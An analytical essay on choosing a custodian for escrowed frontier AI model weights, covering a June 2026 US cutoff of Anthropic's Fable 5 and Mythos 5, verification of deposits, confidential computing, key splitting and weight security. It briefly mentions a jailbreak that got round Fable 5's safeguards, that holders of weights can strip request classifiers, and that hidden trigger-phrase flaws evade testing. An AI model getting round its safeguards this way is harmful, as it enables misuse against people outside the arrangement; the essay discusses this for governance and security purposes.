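# Choosing a custodian for escrowed AI model weights

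## What a custodian of AI model weights would be asked to do

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Companies that build the most capable models, known as "frontier" models, mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. A company, or a government with power over it, can therefore end a customer's access at any time. Weight escrow would reduce that dependence. A third party would hold a copy of the weights and, if access stopped, release it to certain states or run the model on their behalf. Similarly, central banks have long kept gold in foreign vaults, and software firms deposit source code with agents for their customers' benefit. For frontier AI, escrow is still only an idea, and much of its value would depend on who held the copy.

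### The cutoff of June 2026

AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) noted that US export controls had for years covered the chips and tools behind AI but not foreign access to the models. But on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

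Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

The order cited national security and gave no particulars. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic thought this far too little to justify the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through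 a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new frontier models. Its later tests supported its complaint. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong, both before and after the repair.

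Being allied with the United States gave governments no advantage. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union took its case to the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide the matter. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," a European Commission spokesman said, as quoted in Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council said the order had made the "kill switch" real, and recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. President Macron appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy US AI that might be cut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he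 expects progress on broadening access*, which also reported that G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to get round the restrictions. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to relent, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Washington relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 came back worldwide. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader account, saying the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Some allies waited longer. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's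 most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos 5 only in September, though other accounts list ENISA among the bodies that had access in June and lost it.

The cutoff was short and probably did only modest damage to European users, but it changed how much a promise of access is worth. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes the position from Sweden: a private company grants Europe its strongest cyber capability under a licence from a foreign government, which can revoke it at its discretion. Microsoft has told Europeans that it would go to court against an order to suspend its services (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*), but litigation rarely finishes in eighteen days, which is how long the June order lasted. Governments can make promises too, but Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion,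 and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment that same June, reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust its assurances matter less than mutual leverage. In October the US framework for releasing new models was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether it ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

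Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies pool their resources to train their own frontier models. Another fallback is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Escrow is an intermediate option. It would give a state a claim on the supplier's frontier model without the cost of building one, and that claim would not depend on the continued goodwill of the supplier's government.

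### From deposit to release

No company or government had announced an escrow of frontier model weights by early December 2026, so the steps below are hypothetical. A secret escrow could exist, but it would reassure only the states that knew about it. The Stanford memo discusses "assured access" to American models at some length but doesn't mention depositing weights. Related proposals include one from the research organisation Forethought and a Swiss one for a "trust layer".

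Suppose an American company agrees to insure Sweden and Chile against being cut off from its models. The company is the depositor, the United States is the depositor's government, and Sweden and Chile are the beneficiary states. The custodian holds the weights, the keys that decrypt them, or both. The host state is the country where the custodian has its seat, staff or machines, such as Iceland. A contract or treaty among them lists the models it covers, the conditions for release, and the person or board who decides whether those conditions have been met. The company would probably also need an American export licence before anything left the United States.

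The company then encrypts a copy of the weights and delivers it, possibly by hand. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay on US control of AI, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, bound for a supercomputer with no connection to outside networks. Los Alamos was a customer, not a custodian, but a company might deliver weights to a custodian in much the same way.

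Next, the custodian has to check that the weights are intact and current. Encrypted files look alike, so a depositor could hand over a damaged copy or last year's model without anyone noticing until the emergency. The custodian therefore decrypts the weights on isolated machines, runs the model, and compares its answers with those of the commercial service. It also needs the accompanying software, since the weights can't run without it. The custodian repeats the whole procedure whenever the company releases a new model.

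If access stops, Sweden files a claim, and the custodian must decide whether the cause is the event defined in the contract or something else, such as a technical failure, an unpaid bill or a safety recall. If the claim is valid, the custodian releases the weights in one of two ways. It may give Sweden a decrypted copy, or the key to a copy that Sweden already stores. Or it may keep the weights and run the model on its own computers for Swedish users. When the company restores normal service, the custodian can shut down a model that it runs itself, but it can't ensure that Sweden deletes its own copy, even if the contract requires it.

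### How weights differ from gold, uranium and source code

Most experience of international custody concerns metal. Stolen gold leaves a gap on the shelf, and nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium by measuring what is there and comparing it with the books. Copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged, so a custodian cannot prove by taking stock that no one has stolen a copy. Access logs may show the copying, unless the thief has altered them. The most a custodian can do is show that nobody had the opportunity to copy the weights, which is much harder to demonstrate to a suspicious depositor.

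The depositor also keeps the original, so an AI company can go on selling the model as before, whereas a central bank that sends its gold abroad no longer has it at home. In that sense the company gives up little by making a deposit, but the custodian has no leverage over the company because it needs nothing back from the vault.

Weights, unlike gold, become outdated within months because better models appear. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, a state with a claim on a deposit that hasn't been updated for six months could nearly match it with a free open-weight model. The estimate covers only cyber capability, and it may understate the gap. *Anthropic's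 Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a Chinese open model that found many of the same software flaws as Mythos showed no sign of being able to chain them into working attacks on its own. Even so, the deposit would soon have little value if the custodian received new models late or not at all.

A state also needs enough computing power to run the weights. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models fit on a personal device but others require specialised hardware, and a state that wants the best model available will probably need a lot of it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational AI computing power at roughly a tenth of that of the United States, and most individual states have far less. A country without spare data centres could do little with a decrypted copy, so it needs a custodian who can run the model or a third country willing to lend it the machines.

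The last difference matters most to the depositor, because nobody can undo a release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about published weights, and it applies almost as strongly to a copy held by one state, which can make more copies or lose one to a spy. Kahn reports that anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove the classifiers that screen requests, and can always find a jailbreak that defeats the restraint trained into the model. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, depositing the safer version would be close to depositing the dangerous one.

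Of the things already held in escrow, source code is the most similar to model weights. Both are easy to copy, and the firm that deposits them keeps the original. But the usual concern in software escrow is that the supplier will go bankrupt, and if the code for a payroll program leaks, the supplier bears most of the loss. A leak of frontier weights could give a hostile intelligence service a capable hacking tool, and most of the victims would be people who had no part in the escrow.

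### Two ways to fail

A custodian can fail in two ways. In a wrongful refusal, it does not release the weights to a state that is entitled to them, perhaps because a government has pressured it or its machines fail when the release is due. This harms the beneficiary. In a wrongful release, someone with no right to the weights gets them through theft, deception, coercion or error, which harms the depositor, the depositor's government and anyone the new holder attacks.

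Precautions against a wrongful release tend to make a wrongful refusal more likely, and vice versa. Suppose a release needs the signatures of all five of the custodian's directors, and a hostile government has a one-in-ten chance of frightening any given director into refusing. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one director refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If any single director can order a release, the government is very unlikely to block it, but an impostor with a one-in-ten chance of fooling or bribing any given director has a 41% chance of success. Requiring three signatures out of five brings both probabilities below 1%. That calculation still assumes independence, though, and a government that threatens one director will probably threaten the others.

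Storage involves similar trade-offs between preventing theft and keeping the weights available to the beneficiary. Weights on a disconnected drive in a bunker are hard to steal but slow to test, refresh and use. A second copy in another country protects the beneficiary if the first is seized, but it also gives thieves another target. Some measures, above all hiring competent staff, help with both.

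The June order shows how hard it could be for a custodian to decide whether to release the weights. If an escrow of Mythos 5 for the EU had existed that Friday, the EU would have said, correctly, that a foreign government had ended its access overnight. The US government would have said that the model had a dangerous flaw and that this was the worst possible week to hand out copies. The custodian would have had a letter without details and Anthropic's objection that the evidence was verbal and the flaw minor. Two weeks of testing would have done much to settle who was right, but by then the order was nearly over. A contract could say that a safety recall does not count as a cutoff, but then any government that wanted to cut off an ally would have a reason to call its order a safety recall.

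A custodian has reason to wait when it has such doubts, because it can reverse a refusal later but not a release. If it always waits, however, it will never release the weights during a dispute, and disputes are what the beneficiaries are insuring against. Running the model for the beneficiary eases the problem, because the custodian can stop if it turns out to have been wrong. But the beneficiary then depends on the custodian, another foreign party that can cut off its access.

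### Four criteria and five candidates

Possible custodians can be compared on four criteria. One is technical competence, the ability to check a deposit, keep it current and, where the agreement calls for it, run the model for many users at short notice. A custodian without it may refuse wrongfully even when acting in good faith.

Security is the ability to keep the weights and keys from people with no right to them. The adversaries include the intelligence services of large states and the custodian's own staff, so the measures that protect ordinary commercial secrets may well not be enough.

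Legitimacy means that the parties accept the custodian's decisions as rightful, even when they lose. It depends on who appoints the decision-makers, how they vote and whether states outside the arrangement think the arrangement is fair. Without legitimacy, depositors will not hand over their weights, and beneficiaries will keep building substitutes.

Exposure to pressure is how easily others can make the custodian act against its mandate. The host state can use its courts and police, the depositor's government can use export law and sanctions, and whoever funds the custodian can withhold money. Pressure can cause either failure, depending on who applies it.

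There are five candidates. The first is an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The second is a neutral state, most obviously Switzerland. The third is an institution like the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own and which holds assets for them. The fourth is a private escrow agent, since such agents already do this work for software. The fifth is a group of custodians, set up so that no single one can release the weights or block their release. The strength of this option would depend on which of the other four took part.

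## Technical competence: holding weights, holding keys and running the model

The skill a custodian needs depends on what it controls. One body can hold the encrypted file, the key that decrypts it and the computers that run the model, or three bodies in three countries can each hold one. The file is useless without the key, which is typically a string of 32 bytes, short enough to write on a business card. The computers cost the most and are the only part that needs a large permanent staff.

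### Four forms of custody

In the simplest arrangement, the custodian keeps unencrypted weights in a vault. It can test them, run them or hand them over without asking anyone for a key, so a depositor who changes its mind can't obstruct a release. But any employee with access to the machine can copy the weights, so the custodian needs guards and computer security that few civilian organizations have.

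Alternatively, the custodian stores encrypted weights and someone else holds the key. Storage then takes little more skill than running a good archive. The key holder needs careful procedures for identifying a claimant and has to keep the key secret for years without losing it. Neither party can test the deposit alone, and a release fails if either refuses.

Running the model inside protected hardware demands the most technical competence, because the custodian or a contractor has to operate a data centre, keep the service available and deal with misuse. The chips encrypt the computer's memory and stop even its operator from reading it, so users send questions and receive only answers. Depositors would probably prefer this arrangement because nobody outside their company holds a readable copy of the weights.

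The custodian can also send the weights to the beneficiary. Its work then ends, and the beneficiary needs the engineers and machines to run the model. If the state already stores the encrypted file, the custodian only has to judge the claim and send the key in a crisis. This arrangement is cheap and fast for the custodian, but it is the one depositors have the most reason to refuse.

### Checking the deposit

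Checking the files starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for software security, describes a signing format for AI models that lists a hash for every file in the package and covers the whole list with one digital signature. The package includes the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. A custodian that recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list will notice a damaged or missing file at once.

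A matching hash shows only that the custodian has the files the company signed, which could be from an outdated version of the model. Sharif's draft standard for signing weights explicitly excludes methods of checking how a model behaves, so the custodian still has to compare the deposited model's answers with those of the live service.

The two sets of answers won't match word for word, because models choose their words partly at random and the live service may add hidden instructions and filters, so the custodian has to compare scores. Suppose the current model solves 80% of a set of hard problems and last year's solves 70%. With 100 problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about six points, so a ten-point shortfall could be chance. With 1,000 problems, the standard error falls below two points, and the custodian can clearly tell the old model from the current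 one. Detecting a slightly compressed copy that scores one point lower would take roughly 30,000 problems.

Querying the live model for such a test costs little. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the cost of a run of 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on two of Anthropic's models at about $85. The custodian should ask its questions through ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised the tester could answer from the same old model it had deposited. Even then, no number of questions can rule out a hidden flaw that appears only after a secret trigger phrase.

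A stronger check would use protected hardware on the company's side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how one country could confirm that an AI model it had evaluated was the one another country actually used. It proposes running both in protected hardware and showing that their code and weights are the same. In an escrow, the company's live service would produce a signed statement of the hash of its weights, and the custodian would compare it with the hash of the deposit. The company would have to run its commercial service on protected hardware, which is a lot to ask for a precaution.

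A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical substitute for trusted chips. It can guarantee, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, but it slows the model by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. At ten thousand times slower, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 28 hours. A custodian could perhaps tolerate that for a few test questions at each deposit, but not for running the model as a service.

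### Storing and refreshing the weights

Storing the weights is the easy part. A model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. Because drives decay, the custodian keeps several copies and periodically recomputes their hashes to check for corruption. It also has to make sure the accompanying software still works when it replaces its chips.

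Keeping the deposit current is harder. Britain's AISI estimates from two kinds of test that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against a computer network, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

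A deposit's age is the time since its last refresh plus the delay between the model's commercial launch and the custodian having a tested copy. Getting an export licence, sending the weights by courier and testing them could easily take a month. With a refresh every three months, the deposit would be four months old just before the next refresh, and a free model might already equal it. A monthly refresh with the same delay would keep the deposit under about two months old, and so at least two months ahead of free models. With a yearly refresh, free models would match or beat the deposit for six to nine months of every year.

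Models improve unevenly, but this arithmetic treats their progress as steady. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that British and American government testers placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest frontier models.

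A state with a claim on Opus 4.6 would therefore have found its deposit roughly matched on short tasks by June, while one of the April models would probably have kept its lead for longer. Missing one important release could hurt the beneficiary more than receiving every release a month late. A contract that requires a deposit with each new model would be better than one that sets a fixed date. However, a health ministry that wants a model to summarise patient records might be content with a much older model or a free one.

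### Starting the model at short notice

A single drive can store the two-terabyte model, but running it at a useful speed requires enough AI chips to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. A large AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the custodian needs at least 11 chips to load the 2,000 gigabytes of weights. It needs more memory for the conversations in progress. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so a realistic minimum is two servers with 16 chips in total, which leaves about 1,070 gigabytes free.

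Loading the weights takes a little under seven minutes from drives that read five gigabytes a second. Copying the file over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection first would add four and a half hours. Neither delay matters much to a state that has lost access for weeks, and finding the chips to run the model matters more.

At an assumed rent of $4 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost about $560,000 a year. Even a small international body could afford that, and it would have a working copy of the model for tests and a few urgent users. If one copy can serve 500 people at once and a country has 50,000 people using the model at busy times, the custodian needs 100 copies, which would take 1,600 chips and cost $56 million a year. Most of those machines would sit idle until a cutoff. The custodian could rent them out to customers who agree to leave at a few hours' notice, or buy the right to use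 someone else's machines. A seller might find reasons not to honour that right in a crisis, when everyone else who had lost access would also be looking for chips.

Staff are another ongoing cost. Engineers who have never started the model are likely to lose days to mismatched software, so a custodian that promises a quick start has to practice starting the model after every refresh. It also has to run the classifiers that screen requests, watch for misuse, respond to users blocked by mistake, and update the classifiers when people find a way around them. The AI company normally does all this, and in a cutoff its government may forbid it to help.

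### Releasing a key to approved hardware

Protected hardware relies on a technique called confidential computing. A modern server processor can run a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, inside encrypted memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the operating system and the cloud operator cannot read that memory. AI models run mostly on separate chips called GPUs, so those need the same protection.

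A depositor needs more than encryption, because they also have to know which program is running inside the protected memory. The chip therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement about its software that can be checked remotely. NVIDIA's guide *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps. The operator starts a virtual machine from a disk image built by the AI company. A verifier sends it a random number that has never been used before. The processor and the GPU return signed evidence containing this number and "measurements", which are hashes of the loaded software. The new number prevents anyone from reusing old evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values. If it matches, a key broker (a program that guards the decryption key) sends the key into the protected memory, where the model is decrypted and starts to take questions.

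This works well enough for commercial use. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts the speed at 98% of normal, though that is the seller's own figure. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that already use it to guard proprietary weights on customers' premises. Anthropic, a likely depositor, has studied the approach with the security company Pattern Labs in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

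In NVIDIA's design, the AI company controls the keys. It can refuse to release the next key even if the customer owns the building, the servers and the electricity supply. An escrow would have to transfer the key broker to the custodian.

In 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, a file that travels with a model and lists the conditions under which it may be decrypted. Imran Siddique, an executive at OPAQUE, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian both sign the manifest, and the custodian runs the service that releases the decryption key. A machine requesting the key must supply evidence that includes a measurement of its serving software. If someone has modified the software, the measurement no longer matches the approved list and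 the machine gets no key. When the service does release a key, it seals it so that only the machine that supplied the evidence can open it.

There is still little evidence that it works. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites OPAQUE's report that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration runs as a single ordinary program, with a placeholder key and made-up evidence. All 91 of its tests pass, but they check the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

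Siddique also acknowledges that a measurement identifies the software without showing that it is safe, so an approved program that contains a function for exporting the weights can still export them. Somebody at the custodian has to read the code, which is a rarer skill than running it. Pogorelec adds that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's secret key.

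Expiring permissions and joint signatures make sense for a commercial supplier but would cause trouble in an escrow. The machine must renew its permission to run the model on schedule, or stop serving and wipe the key. If renewal depended on the AI company, a government could order the company not to renew, and the beneficiary would lose the escrowed model the same way it lost the original. Joint signatures would cause trouble because the custodian will need to patch the serving software after a cutoff. Each patch changes the measurement, and the new measurement needs a manifest signed by both the custodian and the company, which may no longer be allowed to sign. An escrow contract would have to let the custodian renew and sign alone once it has declared a cutoff. The depositor would then be trusting the custodian's judgement as well as the hardware, which is probably unavoidable.

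### Dependence on chipmakers

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the signature on it, and the chip's manufacturer is the authority behind that signature. Gretzinger, in *The Trust Layer*, proposes a Swiss-based institution that would run frontier models in protected hardware on European soil, but concedes that it would still be exposed to American jurisdiction through the chips. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Gretzinger counts Arm as American too, although it is a British company. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* similarly concludes that the "sovereign" AI products NVIDIA, Microsoft and others sell to governments often rearrange a country's dependence on these firms without ending it.

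Chipmakers publish lists of revoked certificates, and a verifier that follows NVIDIA's guide rejects evidence that relies on one. If the US government ordered a chipmaker to revoke the certificates of the custodian's machines, the key broker would reject sound hardware at the moment of a cutoff. The custodian could save the last good list and ignore later changes. But it also needs revocations to learn that someone has stolen a chip's secret key, so ignoring them protects the beneficiary but puts the depositor at risk. The US government could also order a chipmaker to vouch for a machine that leaks the weights. An American company depositing its own weights has less to fear from this, unless its government wants to spy on what the beneficiary's officials ask the model.

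Gretzinger suggests requiring attestations from several manufacturers, which helps against a defect in one product but not against an order that binds all the manufacturers. Open chip designs, which anyone may manufacture, could remove the dependence on these companies, but Gretzinger estimates that they are five to seven years from production. Until then, a custodian that wants to be safe from the chipmakers needs some way to decrypt the weights without an attestation, and a depositor will see that as a back door. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing AI chips could withstand well-resourced states, so depositors have reason to treat protected hardware as one barrier among several.

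### Splitting the key

Whatever hardware it uses, a custodian that stores the whole key in one place gives a thief one target and a hostile government one person to threaten. The usual remedy is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The depositor picks a random slope, say 5, to define the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives 12, 17 and 22. The depositor reduces these values modulo 11, keeping only the remainders after division by 11, which are 1, 6 and 0. Each holder receives one remainder as a key share.

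If the first two holders meet, they can work out that the slope is 5, because the value rises from 1 to 6 between x = 1 and x = 2. The key is the value at x = 0, which is 1 − 5 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. A thief with only the first share knows that the line has the value 1 at x = 1, but learns nothing about the key, because exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 10. A key of 3, for example, would fit a slope of 9, because 3 + 9 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. For a threshold of three, the depositor uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and k of n needs a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems replace 11 with a prime about 77 digits long.

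Holding a share takes no knowledge of AI. Combining the shares is harder, because whoever does it sees the whole key. The holders should therefore send their shares to protected hardware rather than to a person. A holder who submits a false share will spoil the result, and with only two shares submitted, the basic method can't show who cheated, though later versions can. Losing shares is just as serious, because if two of the three holders lose theirs, the key can't be recovered and the beneficiary's claim is worthless.

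Monthly refreshes would be tiresome if every new model required new key shares. To avoid this, the holders can keep shares of a single master private key. The depositor encrypts each new model's key with the matching public key, which anyone may use, and only the private key can decrypt it, so the shares don't have to change. The holders should still meet for an occasional drill, since otherwise nobody would know until an emergency whether the shares worked.

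### Proving destruction

A custodian may have to delete a deposit because the depositor has withdrawn a faulty model or the agreement has ended. Wiping the drives in front of the depositor's engineers shows that those drives are empty, but does not rule out other copies.

Encryption makes the weights easier to destroy, because every copy of the encrypted file is useless without the key. The custodian can destroy the key and ignore the copies. If it takes three of five shares to recover the key, three holders can destroy theirs in front of witnesses, and the remaining two shares won't be enough. Someone might have copied a share beforehand, and a 32-byte share is easier to copy unnoticed than two terabytes of weights. But nobody could rebuild the key unless three of the five holders had cheated or lost control of a share.

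Protected hardware helps if the key is erased when the machine stops. The Weight Custody Manifest requires the machine to wipe its key when permission lapses, but Siddique acknowledges that OPAQUE's reference code cannot by itself prove that the memory is blank. An inspector could also cut the power, which is crude but convincing. If a vault holds readable weights, the depositor can rely only on the access logs and the staff's word.

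## Security competence: can the custodian keep the weights from being stolen?

Splitting a key among several holders makes theft harder, but each holder must still guard a share. The protection a share needs depends on who wants to steal it. A locked office stops a burglar but not a foreign intelligence service, so a contract that only requires the custodian to be "secure" requires very little. Security competence is better defined as the strongest class of attacker that the custodian can probably keep out for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

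### Five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to military takeover. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred a year. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

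RAND's measures become much more demanding at higher levels, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights also sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and expected that any company attempting it would need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A custodian that implemented everything on RAND's SL5 list would therefore be following the best available advice, but it couldn't be sure that the weights were safe from theft.

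A model like Mythos 5 would interest intelligence services, so its custodian would need at least SL4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for frontier developers, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. An old model needs less security, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is no better than a free one.

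The vault has to withstand patient attackers for longer than the four to seven months by which free models trail. Each deposit soon loses its value, but the beneficiary wants regular refreshes, so a spy who gets in and stays unnoticed receives every new model when the custodian does.

### How well the AI companies protect their weights

No AI company has shown that it can keep out a determined state. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an attacker (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described protections designed to stop most thieves, but excluded state programmes that target the company, about ten private groups with state-like resources, and insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights. *Anthropic's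 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, says that Anthropic still excludes states and sophisticated insiders and believes no other frontier developer can stop them either.

The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Anthropic's August report redacts the caveats on six of the ten security controls it lists. In one lapse that became public, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key in April 2026 that let them use its models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never reached the weights. But the weakness was at an outside supplier, and a custodian would also be an outside organisation with valuable access.

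*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft, written for a task force that wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The design keeps the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with physical limits on how fast data can leave. In May 2026, Anthropic said in its safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little of that effort into physical security.

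A custodian as secure as the depositor could still add risk, because a second copy gives thieves a second place to try. Suppose a hostile state attacks both sites every year, with an independent 5% chance of success at each. The yearly chance of theft rises from 5% to almost 10%. If the custodian is much better defended and the chance there is only 1%, the total is about 6%. If the state can mount only one operation, it will choose the weaker site, and a custodian at least as secure as the depositor adds no risk.

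### The record of international organisations

The organizations that might serve as models for a custodian have suffered a series of intrusions. The table covers the IAEA, the United Nations, the Red Cross, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| Organisation and year | What happened | Time to detection | Disclosure | Attribution |
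|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2012 | Hackers stole contact details of more than 100 experts from a retired server | Unknown | The agency confirmed the theft after the hackers posted the details | A group calling itself Parastoo, which wanted an inquiry into Israel's nuclear activities |
| IAEA, 2013 | Malicious software on some computers in Vienna may have copied data from visitors' USB drives | Apparently months | The agency, in October 2013 | None |
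| OPCW, 2018 | Four men tried to get into the office network from a car parked nearby in The Hague | Dutch intelligence caught them in the act | The Dutch government, almost six months later | Russian military intelligence, according to the Dutch; Russia denied it |
| UN in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | Intruders compromised at least 42 servers | About six weeks | A news outlet, from a leaked report, in January 2020 | None |
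| Red Cross, 2021–22 | Intruders reached data on more than 515,000 people | 70 days | The organisation, one day later | None |
| ICC, 2023 | An attack that the court described as espionage; it published no figure for the loss | Unknown | The court, within about a week of detection | None |
| IMF, 2024 | Intruders got into 11 email accounts | Unknown | The fund, four weeks after detection | None |
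| ICC, 2025 | A second "sophisticated and targeted" attack, which the court said it had contained | Unknown | The court, within days of detection | None |

The Red Cross has given the fullest account. The stolen records covered missing people, their families and detainees, and came from at least 60 national societies, according to ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). In *Cyber attack on ICRC*, ICRC (2022) admitted that it had failed to install a critical security update in time. The data were encrypted, but the intruders could read them by posing as legitimate users. Existing defences missed most of the malicious files, and the organisation noticed the intrusion only when it installed better monitoring tools as part of a planned upgrade. But it had separated its systems from one another, which kept the attackers away from its other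 servers.

The UN was hacked in 2019 for a similar reason. Its technicians had not installed a fix that the software's maker had released months earlier. The UN handled the aftermath much worse than the Red Cross, though. It asked staff to change their passwords without telling most of them why, and the public learned of the attack only when The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, obtained an internal report. Because the UN has legal immunity, it did not have to answer to a data protection authority, as a company in Geneva or Vienna would have. An international custodian would probably have similar immunity, so its depositors would need a contractual right to prompt notice of any breach.

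The Dutch security services stopped the 2018 operation before it could test the OPCW's own defences. The four men also had train tickets to Switzerland, where, according to Dutch officials, they planned to target the laboratory at Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. Swiss neutrality evidently did not deter them. A small custodian may depend heavily on its host state's counterintelligence service, and would be vulnerable if that service wanted the weights itself.

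Victims of cyberattacks rarely find out who attacked them. After the attack on the Red Cross, the organization declined to speculate about who was responsible, although outside analysts suspected a state (The Soufan Center's *Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data* (2022)). An escrow treaty that punished governments for stealing weights would therefore be hard to enforce, and the custodian couldn't count on it to deter theft.

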